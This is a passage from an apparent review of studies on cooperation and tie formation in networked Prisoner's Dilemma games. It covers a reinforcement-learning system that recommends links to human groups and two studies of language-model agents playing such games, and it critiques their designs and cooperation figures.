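The 2018 result is the best evidence that people can manage ties using only their own experience. It differs from the simulations by Leung and colleagues, in which learners who knew only how others had treated them cooperated much less than those who had some information about other games. People start out more willing to cooperate than those learners, so they may need less information to find good partners. But even people who can't see reputations see how their partners treated them. To find out whether payoffs alone are enough, an experimenter would have to show players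 how much they earned from each tie but hide what their partners did.

### Ties recommended by a trained system

In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee and co-authors (2023) had an outside system learn which links a group should create or break. They trained a neural network on simulated groups to recommend these changes, then used it with people who played for real money in groups of 16.

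By the end of the game, 77.7% of players in the 13 groups with this system cooperated, compared with 42.8% in 11 groups on fixed networks. Another 24 groups played under earlier strategies, which separated defectors from cooperators. The trained system instead moved defectors into small neighbourhoods where almost everyone cooperated, and many of the defectors then began to cooperate.

Under the Bush–Mosteller rule, such a move should encourage defectors to keep defecting, because they would earn more. The move's success agrees better with Jordan and colleagues' finding that cooperative neighbours make a defector more likely to switch. It also shows that complete sorting need not be the best arrangement for cooperation. An individual cooperator has good reason to avoid defectors even if the group would benefit from somebody staying with them, but a system that arranges everyone's ties can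 take that benefit into account.

The experiment does not show that people learn by reinforcement whom to connect with, because the system was trained before it interacted with them and its objective was set for the whole group.

### Language models that keep, drop or add ties

Language models can play the same games if a program describes the situation in words and prompts them for a choice. Their weights do not change during the game. After an agent is exploited, its next choice depends on a new prompt that includes the latest events and on what the model learned in training. Such a study can show whether cooperation and ties develop as they do among reinforcement learners or people, but it cannot test whether reinforcement during play causes the pattern.

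Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, used four small, freely available models: Mistral, Llama3, Gemma3 and Phi3. Eight agents played for 16 rounds, each starting with a dollar. Cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After every round, an agent considered one other agent, selected at random, and decided whether to keep or remove their link or, if they had none, whether to add one.

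The agents started on a small-world, a scale-free or a random network. When all eight used the same model, the share of cooperative actions was:

| Model | Small-world | Scale-free | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama3 | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Gemma3 | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| Phi3 | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Fardnia and colleagues conclude that the structure of the random network encouraged cooperation. But the networks also differed greatly in the number of links. In the experiment with mixed models, the eight agents began with an average of 6.25 neighbours out of a possible seven on the small-world network, 3.5 on the scale-free one and 2.5 on the random one.

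The number of links matters because an agent that could not afford to cooperate had to defect. With 6.25 neighbours, cooperating costs about 31 cents a round, so an agent whose neighbours all defect can cooperate for only three rounds. With 2.5 neighbours, it can cooperate for eight. The starting budget may therefore explain part of the difference that Fardnia and colleagues attribute to the shape of the network.

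The wording of the prompt had a larger effect than the network. With mixed models, overall cooperation ranged from 66% to 76% across the three networks. Cooperation was 65% with a neutral prompt, 89% when the prompt told agents to maximise their own wealth, and 93% when it told them to maximise the wealth of society. The large increase under the selfish instruction is odd. The agents may have reasoned that cooperation would earn them more in the long run, or the mention of wealth may have drawn their attention to the gains from cooperating.

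Agents that used the cooperative models gained links, while those using Gemma3 lost them. The human groups similarly added links while cooperation was high and, under the harsher payoffs, cut them when it broke down. However, all the agents could change their links, so the study cannot show whether this option made them more cooperative. Mistral's agents always cooperated, so they had no defectors to avoid.

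### A human experiment replayed with language models

To compare language models with people, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues repeated the 1,229-player experiment with the same networks and payoffs, but replaced each person with a language-model agent. Two cooperators got 7 each, a defector got 10 from a cooperator, and all other payoffs were zero. The prompts called the actions "green" and "brown" to make it less likely that a model would recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents could not choose their ties.

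Nine models produced very different levels of cooperation on the grid. For the rest of the study, the researchers used the model that best matched the human data there, a version of Llama 4. As in the human groups, its cooperation fell at first and then levelled off, at similar levels on both fixed networks. Because the researchers chose the model for its match on the grid, its agreement with the human data there is weaker evidence than it would be for a model chosen in advance.

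The averages also differ in a way that matters for the comparison between fixed and changing networks:

| | People | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 37% | 29% |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29% | 24% |
| Uneven network, fixed | 41% | 31% |
| Uneven network, reshuffled | 32% | 36% |

On the uneven network, people cooperated more when they kept their neighbours than when the network was reshuffled. The agents did the opposite, so a prediction based on them would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

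The language models matched individual behaviour less well. People varied widely in how often they cooperated, and the agents varied much less. On the fixed grid, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 17 percentage points among people and 7 among agents. As a baseline, the researchers used hypothetical identical players who cooperated at random with the average human probability. In two of the four conditions, the fixed uneven network and the reshuffled grid, this baseline reproduced the human spread better than the language models did.

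The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. Their responses were often steeper, and the largest errors usually came after an agent had cooperated. On the fixed grid, their response after a defection sloped in the opposite direction from the human one. When the researchers replaced a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random, some of these errors shrank, but the agents' decision rules still differed from those of people.
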